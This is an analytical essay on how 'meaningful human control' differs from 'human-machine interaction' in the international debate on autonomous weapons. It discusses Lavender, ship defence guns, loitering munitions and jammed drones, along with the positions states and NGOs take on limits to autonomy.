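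One reader of the post doubted that programmers could still control a machine that learns, since they cannot anticipate everything it might learn. The author replied that developers would have to restrict what it could learn and verify the result, but left open whether each significant new behaviour would need its own legal review. Another reader asked whether a programmer's decision to write certain software corresponds to a later assessment that a particular object is a military objective.

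The second, more serious difficulty is that a programmer can decide that the weapon should attack vehicles of a certain shape, but cannot know that a family will be sheltering behind one of them two years later. Moyes's paper rejects programming legal judgement into a machine because the law requires people to judge a specific target at a specific time. The post is right that software carries human decisions into the attack, but so does the trigger of a landmine, and hardly anyone would call that meaningful control. The post's author can answer that a mine usually fails the further test of keeping the operation lawful, but then the dispute is again about which measures are enough.

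### Three roles and five levels

Amoroso and Tamburrini work out what human control requires from the reasons for wanting it. Machines make mistakes that a person would easily notice, so people must act as a safeguard to keep a malfunction from causing an attack on civilians or excessive harm. When a machine has made the targeting decision, it may be impossible to prove in court that anyone had intent or knowledge, so human control must also ensure that somebody can be held responsible. Finally, human dignity requires that a moral agent make decisions about people's lives, and a machine is not a moral agent.

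To perform these roles, people need training and a suitable machine. Operators have to learn where a system tends to go wrong and how to resist automation bias. Designers have to make the system present its data in a form that humans can interpret, with an explanation of why it proposes a target. Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledged in 2019 that the technology for explaining neural networks' decisions was not good enough for the more advanced weapons.

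They then grade control into five levels, slightly modifying a scale by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets within a mission that people defined at activation, with no further human involvement.

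Levels one and two are the default for all weapons. A state could use a lower level of control only under an internationally agreed exception. Each exception would be an "if-then" rule that sets the required level of control based on the mission, its location and how the weapon works.

Level four might be enough for purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. Level three could be acceptable when planners have already chosen the target and an operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It would also be the minimum for weapons that fire at people in places without civilians, such as the South Korean SGR-A1 sentry robot at the edge of the demilitarised zone, because someone must check whether a soldier is wounded or surrendering. Loitering, learning and swarming all make a weapon less predictable, which is a reason to require level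 one or two. None of the suggested exceptions goes down to level five.

Amoroso and Tamburrini designed the scheme to avoid uniform rules that are too permissive or too strict. The Netherlands had argued that commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini found this too permissive for weapons that search for targets of opportunity, because the situation can change after launch. A rule requiring the same strict control of every weapon would restrict missile defences that cause few legal or ethical problems.

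Like the loop labels, the levels describe only a person's position, so an officer who approves targets by the dozen and one who studies each target for a day are both at level three. The requirements on training and design are meant to distinguish these two cases, and a treaty that adopted the levels without those requirements would lose much of the model's value.

Its default rule is also politically demanding. A state that wanted to use a new weapon with less control would first need other states' agreement, whereas under national weapons reviews it decides for itself. Amoroso and Tamburrini doubted that the CCW would soon negotiate such a treaty, but hoped that exceptions for existing defensive systems would reduce the opposition.

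### The objection that people control badly

All these models depend on a person being able to exercise control. Another post on the same blog, ICRC's *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, questions this by comparing Article 36's elements with the way people work with computers. Operators tend to trust a machine's answer without looking for contrary evidence. They may be unable to understand how an AI system reached its result, and may have only seconds to respond if the weapon is fast. The post concludes that an operator could satisfy a legal definition of control without making a moral decision. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) likewise warns that time pressure and complexity may make oversight "more formal than meaningful".

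*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing control with "command" because the demand for control conflicts with the benefits of autonomy. But it defines meaningful human control as direct oversight and intervention by an operator, which is narrower than Article 36's version. Moyes's elements also include predictable technology and accurate information about where the weapon will operate, neither of which depends on how quickly an operator reacts.

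Supporters of meaningful human control see an operator's inability to control a weapon as a reason to restrict the weapon. If nobody can understand its recommendations in the time available, the requirement is meant to rule out that use. This position is consistent, but in missile defence a slower human decision may result in the deaths of a ship's crew. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for defensive systems addresses that case by accepting less human control.

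### Supporters and opponents in 2026

The ICRC still uses the phrase. In the title of its 18 November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), it calls on states to "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force". In its August working paper, the ICRC described testing, predictability and reliability as essential to making control meaningful. The ICRC does not conclude that all autonomous weapons are unacceptable, and Al-Monitor (2026) reported that it was asking for bans on only two categories. In the August paper, it supports prohibiting weapons that target people and weapons whose effects in an attack users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

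In 2020, Human Rights Watch proposed a treaty containing a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control, prohibitions on weapons that inherently lack it, and positive duties to ensure it in the use of all others. Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that Human Rights Watch was coordinating at the time, still calls for such rules. Its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) finds key elements for them in the GGE's text, but warns that the concept of meaningful human control "risks being downplayed" as the talks concentrate on compliance with international law. The campaign holds that control over force is morally important for reasons beyond legal compliance.

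Denmark said before 2016 that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control, and Croatia was open to prohibiting weapons without it. Austria, Brazil and Chile made such control the aim of their 2018 treaty proposal. The campaign counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument in 2026, but that figure does not measure support for the phrase "meaningful human control", since a state can want a treaty and prefer other words for the human role.

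The United States prefers "judgment" to "control", and Russia would let each state choose the form of control. These positions leave no common minimum of the kind Article 36 had in mind.

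## How human-machine interaction differs from meaningful human control

Every weapon involves some form of human-machine interaction, whereas meaningful human control is a standard that a weapon, or a particular use of one, can fail to meet. Kakko (2022), in *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept*, illustrates the difference with a person at a screen who presses "yes" or "no" in response to each action a system suggests. The person makes every decision but has few options beyond those the system offers, and will tend to agree unless they have a reason to doubt the machine. Kakko accepts this as human control, but not as meaningful human control.

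The table compares the two terms on six points. Its interaction column follows principle (c) of 2019, and its control column follows Article 36's version.

| | Human-machine interaction | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of concept | A relation between people and a weapon, which anyone can describe | A standard for that relation |
| Threshold | None; the "quality and extent" depend on several factors | Enough understanding and influence to direct the use of force and answer for it, though states have not agreed how much that is |
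| Object | The weapon system as a whole | The individual attack and its effects |
| Moment | Any stage from design to review after use | Close enough to the attack for the information to be current; earlier work counts if it helps |
| Who must act | Nobody in particular | The people who plan the attack or decide on it, with support from designers, testers and intelligence staff |
| What would count as a breach | An unlawful use of the weapon | An attack that nobody understood or could limit well enough, whatever it hit |

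Supporters of meaningful human control disagree about how much control is required, but they all accept that some weapons, or some uses of them, have too little. The concept of human-machine interaction sets no minimum, so it gives no basis for finding that a weapon or use falls short.

Principle (c) is not binding, so "breach" is a loose term for failing to follow it, but an unlawful attack would at least show that the human-machine interaction had failed. Meaningful human control can fail without any visible harm. Suppose an officer approves a strike without opening the file, and the bomb happens to hit an ammunition depot with no civilians nearby. An investigator who looked only at the result would find nothing wrong, even though the officer may have broken the duty to check the target and did not meaningfully control the attack.

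Control therefore does not require interaction during the attack itself, although it does require design and testing, which count as interaction in the widest sense. Interaction is also not sufficient for control, as the reports about an Israeli targeting system illustrate.

### Lavender: approval within seconds

Lavender is software that the Israeli military has reportedly used to mark people in Gaza as targets. It is not an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch (2024) classes it as a data-processing system, because a person decides separately whether to attack. That separate decision makes Lavender a good test of whether a human decision amounts to control.

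The legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak explained how the system works in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German news site Netzpolitik. They say the military combines data such as phone locations, payments, video surveillance and family relations. The software takes the data of a small set of confirmed militants and searches for other people with similar data. It gives everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Officers then set a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a target.

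The choice of threshold may matter more than any later approval. If officers lower it by a few points, the list grows, and the added names are the ones with the weakest evidence. The officer who sets the threshold does not judge any particular attack, and the analyst who approves a name has no influence on how the list was made.

A score also measures how closely a person resembles known militants, which does not establish that the person belongs to an armed group. Human Rights Watch points to a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Israel's signals intelligence unit, which describes a very similar "target machine". In the book, signs of suspicion could include belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant or repeatedly changing phones, but many civilians in a war zone change phones too. The laws of war presume that a person is a civilian, and Human Rights Watch argues that the scores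 reverse this presumption.

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, gave the first detailed account of the human role. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the army relied almost completely on the system in the first weeks of the war, when the system marked as many as 37,000 people. Officers did not have to check why the software had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure that it was a man, and said that people were often a "rubber stamp". The army reportedly knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

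At 20 seconds a name, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If the error rate held for the whole list, the list contained some 3,700 mistakes. Checking that each person was male would catch few of them, because male civilians would pass too. These figures are rough, and the list is not a count of strikes, but they indicate how little such a check could achieve.

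The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In its response to the Guardian, it denied using any artificial intelligence system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. Commanders must also weigh the expected civilian harm separately for each strike.

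Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with the army's own material. Human Rights Watch found a February 2023 presentation in which a senior officer of the signals intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or based on the same technology. However, the presentation is not evidence that analysts skipped their checks. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used its tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

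Fortune (2024) also could not verify what Abraham's unnamed sources had said. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, the British defence institute RUSI finds evidence that the army used these tools more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully assess the reports without access to the army's systems.

The speed is hardly in dispute. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the Israeli army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. According to Human Rights Watch, Israeli officers have said publicly that the tools let them generate as many targets in days as they previously did in a year.

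The documentary *NAZA*, released in September 2026, presents new testimony. Its title is the Israeli army's abbreviation for "collateral damage". Its directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), say in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* reports that the soldiers say each potential strike on an alleged combatant has a number of civilian deaths that the army considers acceptable.

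The film adds witnesses, but it is not fully independent of the 2024 report because Abraham worked on both and the directors had already published some of the testimony in articles. Writing in the Jewish Chronicle, Zlochin (2026, *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*) argues that the film presents a system for minimising casualties as deliberate mass killing, and doubts that its witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. The army's chief of staff called the film "an attack on the State of Israel". Columbia Journalism Review reports that the army had not yet seen the film when Israel's security service asked whether it was investigating.

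Two academic papers from June 2026 are also critical. Woodcock and Rehak find that the use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of humanitarian law. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) concludes that operators can defer to the system, which leaves less opportunity to contest its output. Rehak credits journalists' investigations for much of what outsiders know about Lavender's data, so these legal and technical analyses rely on the reported facts and do not independently confirm them. How carefully analysts checked most targets remains unknown.

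Both sides nevertheless agree that a person approved the strikes. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes Israel's claim that a human operator must always approve an attack, and the officers in Abraham's report also describe people authorising the bombings. They dispute how much the person knew and considered before approving. Human-machine interaction took place on both accounts, but on the officers' account it was close to worthless.

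The guiding principles concern autonomous weapons, so principle (c) applies to Lavender only by analogy. The principle's requirements on form and timing would be easy to meet, since engineers, officers, analysts and commanders all take part in the process. It sets no minimum time or amount of information for an approval, so any objection would have to rest on its purpose of ensuring lawful use. Human Rights Watch says that Israeli forces would violate the laws of war if they acted on Lavender's output without sufficient scrutiny and harmed civilians as a result. If that happened, the interaction failed under principle (c), but a critic would first have to show that the attacks were unlawful.

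The process the officers describe fails the standard of meaningful human control, and this is clear without examining any individual strike. A person who knows only that a target is male can't judge whether he is a fighter, and would also approve him if he were not. The process the army describes, in which each target is examined independently, could amount to real control. The standard can't be used to establish which account is true, but it does show what an investigator should look for: the time analysts spent on each name, the evidence they had and the share of names they rejected. If analysts accepted nearly every name on a list with a known error rate of 10 per cent, their approval added very little human control.

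*NAZA* also includes testimony from an officer who recalled hundreds of cases in which he knew in real time that a family was at home, with a television on or a baby crying, and then cleared the strike. This is awkward for supporters of meaningful human control, because the officer did not lack information and the attacks may well have been under human control, however terrible or unlawful they were. A rule on control alone would not protect civilians from people who understand exactly what they are doing. Principle (c) is stricter in such a case because it incorporates the whole law of attack, including proportionality.

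The scale of such attacks raises another problem. The army said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a commentary in +972, Ben Daniel (2026) contrasts this with the 51-day war of 2014, when the army attacked fewer than half as many. Ben Daniel argues that software made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, defensible decisions, and that the laws of war apply to attacks one at a time. Article 36's version of control also applies to individual attacks, so it has the same weakness. Principle (c) is not limited to single attacks and would allow a state to examine the whole process, but does not require it to.

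### A ship's gun on automatic

Close-in defence guns such as the American Phalanx are a warship's last protection against missiles. In automatic mode, the gun's radar detects an approaching object, the software checks its speed and course, and the gun fires without waiting for a person to approve. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds. A sailor watching the display with a hand near the switch has hardly any time to recognise a mistake and act on it.

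In *Stepping back from the brink*, the political scientist Frank Sauer (2021) still considers a frigate's automatic defences to be under human control if three conditions hold. The system must be designed to fire only at incoming anti-ship missiles, the crew must use automatic mode only for brief periods, and the ship must be at sea, where the environment is uncluttered.

These conditions replace the operator's approval of each shot. A captain who switches the gun to automatic knows quite precisely what it will shoot at, because few other objects approach a ship the way an anti-ship missile does. The decision covers minutes, so the captain's knowledge of the surroundings has little time to go out of date. A missile also has nobody on board. The crew has control over the weapon without interacting with it during the attack, so control does not require such interaction.

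The amount of human-machine interaction needed depends more on the conditions of use than on the gun. Sauer contrasts the frigate with a tank that operates in a city and uses artificial intelligence to aim its gun faster. For the tank, a person with a good understanding of the situation would have to trigger every shell, so its gun needs much more interaction than the frigate's to reach the same standard.

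Kakko is more sceptical and compares existing missile defences to the screen with the "yes" and "no" buttons. Because machines make errors and people tend to believe them, Kakko sees human control in these systems but not meaningful control. This criticism is strong wherever the crew depends on the screen to know what is out there, but weaker on an empty sea, where the crew also knows that there is nothing else to hit. Kakko's example comes from a busier place. In 1988 an American warship with the Aegis system shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an F-14 fighter. The ship's captain authorised the shot, but his approval did not correct the mistake.

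Under principle (c), the gun in open sea is acceptable because interaction "may take various forms" and this form suits its operational context. Under meaningful human control, it is acceptable because the captain can foresee and limit what it will do. The difference matters in practice when the ship approaches a busy harbour. If a navy has defined the operational context once as "use at sea", it can say that it has already determined the right interaction. Under meaningful human control, however, the captain's earlier judgement no longer covers the situation, and somebody has to decide again whether to leave the gun on automatic.

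In the early years of the Geneva talks, some states tried to keep such guns out of the debate by calling them "automatic" rather than "autonomous". Sauer objects that engineers have no agreed boundary between the two, and thinks the kind of target matters more. A standard of control makes this exemption unnecessary, since guns that meet its conditions are acceptable and any others should be open to criticism.

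### A munition that hunts radars

The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition that searches an area for enemy radar signals and dives on their source. Sauer considers it probably the best example of an existing weapon that selects and engages targets without human supervision. As with the frigate's gun, nobody approves the individual strike, but the Harpy attacks objects on the ground, over a much longer period and in places the crew may not be able to see.

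A state could defend the Harpy under principle (c) without much difficulty. Engineers restricted it to certain radar signals, testers and lawyers can review it, and a commander chooses where to send it. The principle does not require that anyone be able to recall the Harpy. If the state has considered the context and the munition's capabilities, and the attacks are lawful, the interaction has achieved its purpose.

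Whether the commander has meaningful control depends on the mission. In one mission, intelligence staff have located an air-defence battery in open desert, and the commander releases the munition over it for twenty minutes. In another, the commander sends the munition over a populated province that probably contains enemy radars, and it stays there until its fuel runs out. In both missions the crew programs the munition, launches it and waits. But the first commander knows roughly what the munition will hit and what is around the target, while the second knows only what type of radar it will hit. Under Article 36's version of meaningful human control, the first mission could pass and the second should fail.

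The second mission is difficult mainly because of proportionality. An air-defence radar is almost always a military object, so its signal is good evidence that the target itself is lawful. But the signal does not show who lives near the radar, and the enemy can drive a mobile radar into a town while the munition is still searching.

Supporters of meaningful human control disagree about the Harpy's desert mission. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat loitering as a reason to have a person choose the target, so even twenty minutes over a known battery would need an internationally agreed exception. Sauer suggests that all targets other than incoming munitions might require more human involvement. Moyes's elements are easier to satisfy because good information and tight limits can make up for the lack of a final approval. All three versions of the concept, however, would rule out the mission over the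 province.

Principle (c) allows a state to distinguish between the two missions, because the "operational context" is one of the factors to consider. But a state that used the same procedure for both could still claim to have followed the principle, at least until an attack turned out to be unlawful.

### A drone that has lost its link

In the war in Ukraine, pilots on both sides steer small attack drones by video link, and each side jams the other's links. The picture often breaks up in the last part of the flight, when the drone is low and close to the enemy's jammers. Some drones therefore carry software that follows the image of a vehicle the pilot has marked on the screen, so that the drone continues towards it even if the link fails. Sauer lists this protection against disrupted communications among the main military attractions of autonomy.

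If a drone flies at 25 metres a second and loses its link 500 metres from a target vehicle, it flies the last 20 seconds without its pilot. If a child ran up to the vehicle, the pilot could not turn the drone away, as they could with a working link, just as a gunner cannot redirect a shell after firing it. Armies have long accepted this loss of influence for artillery, because the gunner or a commander chose the target shortly beforehand.

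On this description, the drone may not be an autonomous weapon, because the pilot has already determined a specific target. Principle (c) would then not apply. Meaningful human control would still apply, because it concerns the use of force and not a category of machines. The pilot would have a good claim to have exercised it, because they saw the vehicle, chose it and knew to within seconds when the drone would strike.

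This claim depends on what the software does when it loses sight of the vehicle, for example behind smoke or trees. Engineers could program the drone in at least three ways:

- It breaks off the attack and crashes somewhere harmless or destroys itself.
- It searches for the same vehicle and attacks only if it finds it again.
- It attacks the nearest object that resembles a military vehicle.

In all three versions, the pilot marks one vehicle and then loses the link. In the first, the drone hits the vehicle the pilot chose or nothing. In the second, control depends on how reliably the software can tell one lorry from another and how long it is allowed to search. In the third, the drone becomes a small loitering munition just when the pilot can no longer see anything, and it may then hit something no person has looked at.

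Meaningful human control would permit the first version in most circumstances, permit the second with a short time limit and prohibit the third wherever civilians might be present. Principle (c) would apply to the third version, if not to an earlier one, because the machine picks the target itself. It would require the state to consider "the characteristics and capabilities" of the system as a whole, which ought to include how it picks targets. But it would not require the state to choose a different version if the state expected the attacks to be lawful.

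Outsiders would find it hard to check which version an army uses because, as Sauer points out, nobody can tell how much a weapon depends on human input by inspecting its exterior. A software update could turn the first version into the third overnight without changing the drone's appearance or the pilot's training.

### Could the difference be only verbal?

A critic could accept all these verdicts and still deny that they involve two concepts. Principle (c) already refers to the "quality and extent" of interaction and to factors for determining them. Suppose states specified both in full for every kind of weapon. They might allow a ship's gun to fire by itself only at missiles, in open sea and for short periods, and set a maximum area and search time for a radar-hunting munition. The finished text would specify for a commander what people must know, decide and be able to stop in each case.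 Supporters of meaningful human control want exactly such a text, so on this view both terms refer to the same standard, "human-machine interaction" before states have filled in the details and "meaningful human control" afterwards.

Several writers on control support this argument. Sauer himself explains that control by design requires "a minimum standard of human–machine interaction", which defines part of control in terms of interaction. Kakko regards "human-machine interaction", "appropriate human involvement" and similar phrases as essentially the same because they all refer to the human's role. Kakko also notes that an Article 36 briefing paper offered "sufficient" and "appropriate" as alternatives to "meaningful".

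Heather Roff makes the most detailed case, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. In her view, meaningful human control means the processes and rules by which people govern the use of force before, during and after a war. That description is close to the life-cycle view of interaction. She says the term never meant physical control over a weapon, which nobody has had since the first archer released an arrow. She also warns that insisting on a person at the trigger can lead to absurd results, since it would favour an unguided mortar over a more accurate autonomous weapon that did less harm. Her own example is an aircraft that flies to a set of coordinates, assesses the threats there, picks a missile, fires it and returns. She thinks this aircraft could be permissible under both "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment".

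The argument holds for finished rules. If a treaty prohibited any munition from searching for longer than thirty minutes without a new human decision, commanders would have the same duty whether the article was headed "interaction" or "control". States that can't agree on a term could still agree on limits, and a delegation would be wrong to reject a good limit because of its heading.

The argument fails for the terms as they stand because it relies on the word "right". A full account of the right temperature for storing a vaccine, for example, is a storage standard, but writing one requires knowing what spoils the vaccine, and the word "temperature" alone doesn't provide that. States likewise need a criterion for how much human-machine interaction is enough, and they can't find it by describing the interaction more fully. Principle (c) supplies one criterion, legal compliance, but does not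 specify what human involvement compliance requires.

The choice of term also matters while the details of the requirement are unsettled. Commanders may delegate some of their authority, and Roff thinks the dispute among states is mainly about how much of it they may delegate to a machine. If the requirement is interaction, a state can meet it by describing who does what. If it is meaningful human control, the state has to argue that the people involved have enough understanding and influence, and other states can reply that they don't. Roff complains that the standard for "meaningful" has become a set of sliding goalposts, and a state that wants to know in advance whether its weapon will pass has good reason to agree with her. An interaction requirement would give that state certainty, but only because a description is always enough to pass.

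People also disagree about the purpose of human involvement, and better drafting could not remove that disagreement. Kakko imagines a machine that makes the right choice 99 times out of 100, as often as a person does. Accuracy then gives no reason to prefer the person. If the purpose of interaction is only to keep attacks lawful, the human role could shrink as machines improve, until people did little more than switch them on. Kakko replies that somebody must answer for the hundredth case, and a machine cannot. The other guiding principles address this by requiring human responsibility and accountability. But a commander could accept responsibility in advance for everything a machine does without considering the people it will kill. Those who want only lawful attacks and an accountable commander could allow this weapon, while those who believe that a moral agent must make the decision to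 kill could not, even if both groups agreed on every detail of how people interact with it.

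## How the circumstances of use change the human role

A captain can have control over a ship's gun in automatic mode in open sea but not near a harbour, because it is harder to predict there what the gun will hit. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, traces the problem to the assumptions people make at launch. The crew assumes, for instance, that whatever matches the target profile will be a lawful target and that no civilians will be close to it. These assumptions may no longer be true when the weapon strikes, at a time and place the crew did not choose. Circumstances change the human role by making such assumptions more or less reliable, or by making it easier or harder for someone to intervene when they fail.

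### What each circumstance changes

The type of target determines how quickly a lawful target can become an unlawful one. A warship or an incoming missile is a military object whatever it is doing. A bridge is a military objective only while its use or position helps an army, and a house occupied by soldiers stops being one when they move out. Boulanin and colleagues accept that a user may sometimes launch a weapon against warships and rely on every match being a lawful target. For a bridge, someone has to keep checking whether it is still a military objective. The ICRC therefore wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", a limit the GGE had dropped from its draft by the summer of 2026.

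People are the most difficult targets because whether they may lawfully be attacked can change quickly. A soldier can surrender or collapse from a wound within seconds, and a civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that limits on the weapon and where it is used are unlikely to be enough when the targets are people. Someone would have to supervise every attack or choose each target, and if a person chooses each target, the weapon is no longer autonomous. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which using an autonomous weapon against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

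An autonomous weapon may misidentify civilians as a target, or it may hit the right target and harm civilians nearby. A better sensor helps only with misidentification. Harm to bystanders depends on the size of the blast and on who is there at the time. A commander can foresee who will be there in an empty desert, but not in a town where people come and go.

A larger area contains more objects that might match the target profile, and the commander usually knows less about each part of it. A longer mission gives the area more time to change. The area can also change between when people set the weapon's limits and when they launch it. Human Rights Watch (2025) told the GGE that preset limits become less effective the further ahead people set them. A no-strike list that staff drew up in March won't include a field hospital that opened in May, even if the mission in June lasts only ten minutes.

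Boulanin and colleagues treat an attack as starting when the weapon is activated, because anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger from then on, even before the sensors have found it. On this view, a six-hour search endangers a farmer whose lorry fits the profile for all six hours, not just for the few seconds of the final dive.

The number of engagements matters because the commander makes one judgement beforehand, and each strike then changes the situation for the next. Rescuers arrive, drivers leave the road, and destroying a fifth radar may bring less military advantage than destroying the first. Faults also repeat, because software that misreads one civilian lorry will probably misread another of the same model. The GGE on LAWS included the number of engagements in its December 2025 list of things to limit, alongside target types, duration and geographical scope.

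The speed of operations determines whether a supervisor can intervene effectively. At a GGE consultation in May 2025, the Interagency Institute warned that human control is meaningful only while operations stay within human cognitive limits (Varella, 2025, *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*). Human Rights Watch likewise said that the value of a "kill switch" depends on how much time the operator has. The communication link adds a delay, which Boulanin and colleagues put at anything from milliseconds to minutes. With a one-minute delay, an operator could not stop a munition that dives on its target in ten seconds.

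Finally, an operator may be able to relax while a munition flies towards its search area, but not once it is armed and looking for targets. Supervision also requires a working link, which the enemy may jam, as both sides do in Ukraine. Planners who rely on supervision to make a mission acceptable therefore have to consider whether it would still be acceptable without a link. If not, they need a limit that works without one, such as a mechanism that ends the mission when the signal is lost.

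### Limits in place of a supervisor

The three means of control that Puscas listed (over the weapon's parameters, over its environment and through interaction during use) come from this study by SIPRI and the ICRC. Limits on the weapon can include a fail-safe that makes it stop, return or destroy itself if it leaves its boundaries. Limits on the environment can include an exclusion zone for ships and aircraft, or barriers and voice warnings on land.

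Limits on the circumstances of use can stand in for supervision because they make it less likely that an assumption will turn out to be wrong and need a supervisor to correct it. If a navy keeps all civilian traffic out of a stretch of sea for twenty minutes, a supervisor has few mistakes to correct.

Boulanin and colleagues would allow this substitution only rarely. They consider supervision necessary in all but the most static and predictable environments. They think some weapons that attack objects may not need it, provided the other limits make the user sufficiently certain that civilians are not at risk. Elsewhere in the study, however, they write that users would need to combine all three means in every foreseeable scenario, which allows no exceptions. The two statements are compatible if combining all three is the norm and anyone who wants to do without a supervisor has to justify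 it. At a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, experts worked through fictional missions on land, at sea and in the air, and no single combination of measures suited every mission.

Armed forces have a practical reason to prefer limits, since supervision takes a lot of people while a time limit needs nobody after launch. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, in which the number of people needed equals the number of vehicles plus the number of payloads, plus one safety officer. Twenty drones with one payload each would need 41 people.

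When many missiles attack a ship at once, a person cannot assess each of them in time, so strict limits on the weapon's targets and surroundings have to make up for the weak supervision. A supervisor can make up for loose limits only with enough time, a clear view of the target and a working link to the weapon.

Limits on the environment have worked poorly on land. Nobody can supervise a mine, so armies relied on fences, warning signs and landmarks to keep people away. Boulanin and colleagues judge that these measures did not protect civilians well enough, and states prohibited antipersonnel mines in 1997. A fence has to last as long as the mine does, which may be decades, whereas an exclusion zone around an air-defence battery is needed only while the battery is switched on, and the crew is there to enforce it.

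Most states accept that limits of this kind can be a form of human control. At the May 2025 consultation, Germany said that people would mostly exercise control before the weapon selects and engages a target. Australia did not think control during selection and engagement was always necessary, and France described a framework of limits on time, space and objectives, with more direct control in some situations. Russia also counted limits on target types, duration, area and scale as human control. In September 2026, shortly before the GGE finalised its report, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood the text not to require constant direct control, according to the United Nations transcript.

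According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, the group had already concluded that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. The states have not agreed on how tight these limits should be or who sets them.

### An example with invented figures

All the figures in this example are invented. A drone with plenty of missiles searches for enemy lorries and attacks every vehicle that it takes for one. Civilian vehicles that resemble the target appear at a rate of 0.5 per square kilometre per hour, and the system mistakes 1% of them for enemy lorries. The expected number of wrong attacks is then

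0.5 × area in square kilometres × hours × 0.01.

If the mistakes are independent of each other, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n), where n is the expected number.

| Mission | Similar civilian vehicles | Expected wrong attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² for half an hour | 2.5 | 0.025 | about 2.5% |
| 100 km² for half an hour | 25 | 0.25 | about 22% |
| 10 km² for six hours | 30 | 0.3 | about 26% |
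| 100 km² for six hours | 300 | 3 | about 95% |

The system is equally accurate in all four missions. Cutting the area to a tenth divides the expected number of wrong attacks by 10, cutting the time from six hours to half an hour divides it by 12, and doing both divides it by 120. To achieve the same reduction without limiting area or time, a supervisor would have to stop 119 of every 120 wrong attacks.

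Modest limits on a mission can still leave a high risk of a wrong attack. If the commander of the largest mission cuts it from six hours to three, the expected number of wrong attacks falls from 3 to 1.5, but the chance of at least one is still about 78%. Narrowing the target profile has the same effect as reducing the search area. If engineers reduced the error rate from 1% to 0.1%, the largest mission would have an expected 0.3 wrong attacks, the same as if it searched one-tenth of the area.

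Limiting the number of engagements caps the damage without making the first error much less likely. If the drone had to stop after one attack of any kind, it could make at most one mistake, but the chance of that mistake could be as high as 95% if no real target came along first.

Smaller missions also find fewer enemies. If the enemy's lorries are spread evenly, an army would have to fly 120 of the smallest missions to search as much as the largest one does, and it would again expect three wrong attacks. The limits do not improve the ratio of wrong attacks to right ones, but they give someone 120 chances to look at new information before the next launch, move the search to where the enemy is, or call it off. A commander who approves all 120 missions in the morning and does not look again loses most of that benefit.

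In practice, mistakes are often not independent. Refugees may arrive in a convoy of thirty similar lorries, and software that misreads one may misread them all. For the same expected number of mistakes, clustering makes both an error-free mission and a very bad one more likely. The calculation also leaves out people standing next to a real enemy lorry.

### "Context" as flexibility or loophole

From 2025 until the summer of 2026, the GGE's drafts referred to "context-appropriate" human judgement and control. Supporters believed the word "context" made one standard workable for very different weapons. Brazil called the phrase an elegant way to reflect that the necessary control varies with the system, its surroundings and its mission. The United Kingdom argued that people cannot make informed judgements about a weapon or control its effects without considering the context. Australia supported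 the phrase as "a pragmatic compromise" and described meaningful human control as vague.

Ireland gave the clearest account of how such a standard might work. Systems on the open sea might need less direct control than those in towns, and targets that are harder to distinguish would require more human judgement. The assessment would also cover how predictable the weapon is and how reliably people can use it within the law. Context would determine how much control a weapon needs but would not excuse a lack of it, and weapons that could not meet the standard would be prohibited.

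The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the phrase. The United States said that it was new, that IHL did not require it, and that it would lead to "a subjective approach that varies in its implementation depending on the state". Russia also worried about subjective interpretations. This objection fits a little awkwardly with both states' own positions, since the US directive uses the flexible word "appropriate" and Russia wants states to choose their own methods of control. The United States suggested spelling out the existing rules and the specific measures for following them instead. Article 36 replied that the draft already did this, using the phrase as shorthand for the measures listed below it. If so, the disagreement is mostly about the heading. The Republic of Korea suggested explaining the phrase in a footnote or a one-page note.

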